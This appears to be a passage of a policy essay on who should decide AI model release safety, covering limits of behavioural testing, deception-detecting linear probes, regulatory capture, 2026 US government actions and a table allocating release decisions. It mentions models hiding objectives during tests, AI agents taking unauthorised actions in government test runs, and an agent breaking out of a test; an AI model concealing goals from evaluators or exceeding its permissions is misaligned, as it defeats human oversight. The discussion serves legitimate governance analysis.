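More access does not help outside evaluators if nobody knows how to verify the claim they are checking. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot show that it has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during every test produces the same results as a model that never had one. Better tests make concealment harder but do not remove this problem.

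The argument is narrower than the paper's title. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and Seth and Sankarapu consider them adequate for many claims about bias and robustness. The difficulty is with claims that something, such as deception, is absent, and these claims matter most once a company lets a model work for days without supervision.

One remedy is to examine the model's internal activity with a "linear probe", a simple statistical tool that detects patterns such as those accompanying deceptive answers. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if one answer in a thousand were deceptive, a probe would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer it caught.

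Using such tools requires access to a model's weights and internal activity, which outside evaluators seldom get. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want to add this access to companies' existing voluntary arrangements with evaluators. They accept that methods for looking inside models are not yet mature enough to give conclusive answers. They also rated how far outsiders could check the claims behind each law, and rated SB 53 lower than the EU's Act. That comparison depends partly on their judgement, because SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risk but does not explicitly require proof that a model has no hidden objectives.

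An outside verifier could therefore approve a dangerous model in good faith. Still, a verifier who reported that nobody can currently tell whether a model is dangerous would be more useful than a company that treated the lack of evidence as a sign that the model was safe.

### The case against giving the decisions to governments

Governments have fewer experts than the companies they would supervise. Freedman and Hadfield, who support regulation, accept that most people with expertise in the safety of advanced AI work for the developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the office could raise the amount of computing power at which the law applies but not lower it, so it could do nothing if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

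Many governments have set up expert bodies without giving them authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer. Only 22% of the provisions it identified were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

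Governments can still acquire expertise, given money and time. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions in ten of its own test runs. A government that can find such problems itself can make informed decisions without having to trust companies.

Regulators can also become too close to the companies they regulate. They depend on a company for access, and the people who can understand its systems have often worked for an AI company or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period before staff move between regulators and companies, but admit that this would only reduce the dependence. Industry can also shape the law. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* attacked an "aggressive auditing regime" in a draft federal bill, while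 Sam Altman told reporters in July that independent federal audits made "a lot of sense". His support could be sincere, but a company may also welcome a single federal system that its rivals have to pay for and that states cannot make stricter.

The newsletter writer thezvi worries in *AI #179 Part 2* that if the official in charge of the FRONTIER Act did not want to enforce it, nobody else could step in, because the states would have permanently lost the power to make their own rules. thezvi had not yet studied the whole bill, and its text is somewhat more reassuring, since the US attorney general could sue without that official's help. But state attorneys general appear to need regulations from the official before they can take part, and no company would need a licensed verifier until the official had licensed one.

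The events of 2026 show the opposite danger, that a government may act forcefully and explain little. In June, President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a licence requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. When the White House later sent companies its draft testing framework, thezvi described the framework as "'voluntary' (read: mandatory)".

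The government may have had good reasons. Ted Lieu, a Democratic sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, cited the same two Anthropic models as examples of AI with "insufficient guardrails". But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company, or whether they would have been more lenient with a company that had pleased the administration. Secrecy at AI companies causes the same problem, but a government can do more with power that outsiders cannot check.

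This is a reason to limit the government's power by law, since the administration acted without a statute defining when it could withdraw a model. The FRONTIER Act would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before a final order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the government could renew a final order with a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and appeal to a court, and Congress would receive every order. No federal official could restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way. An administration could still use export controls again for a different reason, such as national security.

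### Which decisions could move outside the company?

The eight choices that a company faces before it updates a model do not all have to be made by the same people.

| Choice | Who could make it | What would remain for others |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a material improvement | A regulator, with a simple rule it revises often | The company applies the rule, and a verifier samples the updates it exempted |
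| Which version to test | The company | A verifier confirms that it was the most capable version |
| Which tests to run | The company, above an outside minimum | A verifier adds tests of its own |
| How long testing may take | A regulator sets a minimum for the most dangerous abilities | The company can always take longer |
| What result is worrying | A public authority sets the acceptable level of risk | The company and the verifier estimate the risk separately |
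| Who learns the result | The law | The company protects real secrets, and a verifier reads the full version |
| Who can delay the launch | The company, and a public authority in an emergency | A court reviews the authority's order |
| What to publish | The law | A verifier checks the reasons for anything the company removes |

Outsiders are best placed to make choices that depend on values, such as how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product. That isn't a technical question, so an engineer at OpenAI has no better claim to answer it than a nurse whose hospital might lose its computers. Outsiders can also set deadlines and reporting duties, because these require little knowledge of any particular model.

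Only the company can do the work that depends on close knowledge of a model, such as drawing out its full abilities or repairing a safeguard. Outside verifiers can only check that work. If a regulator chose every test in advance, companies would prepare for those tests and nobody would look for new dangers. Verifiers can still repeat some of the company's tests, interview the staff who ran them and report any access they were refused.

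AI companies have to make some decisions without waiting for outsiders. When an agent breaks out of a test at two in the morning, the engineer on duty has to be able to shut it down without calling a government office. The company also has to decide how to train a model long before a verifier has anything to examine. Outsiders can ask afterwards whether the engineer had the authority to act and whether anyone had warned against the training plan.

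Sometimes neither the company nor outsiders can measure a danger. OpenAI assumed the worst about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability but not about its autonomy. A regulator could have prevented this inconsistency, even without a better test, by requiring companies to treat a severe danger as present until they had good evidence that it was absent. That rule would delay some harmless models, and the public could reasonably argue about whether the delay was worth it.
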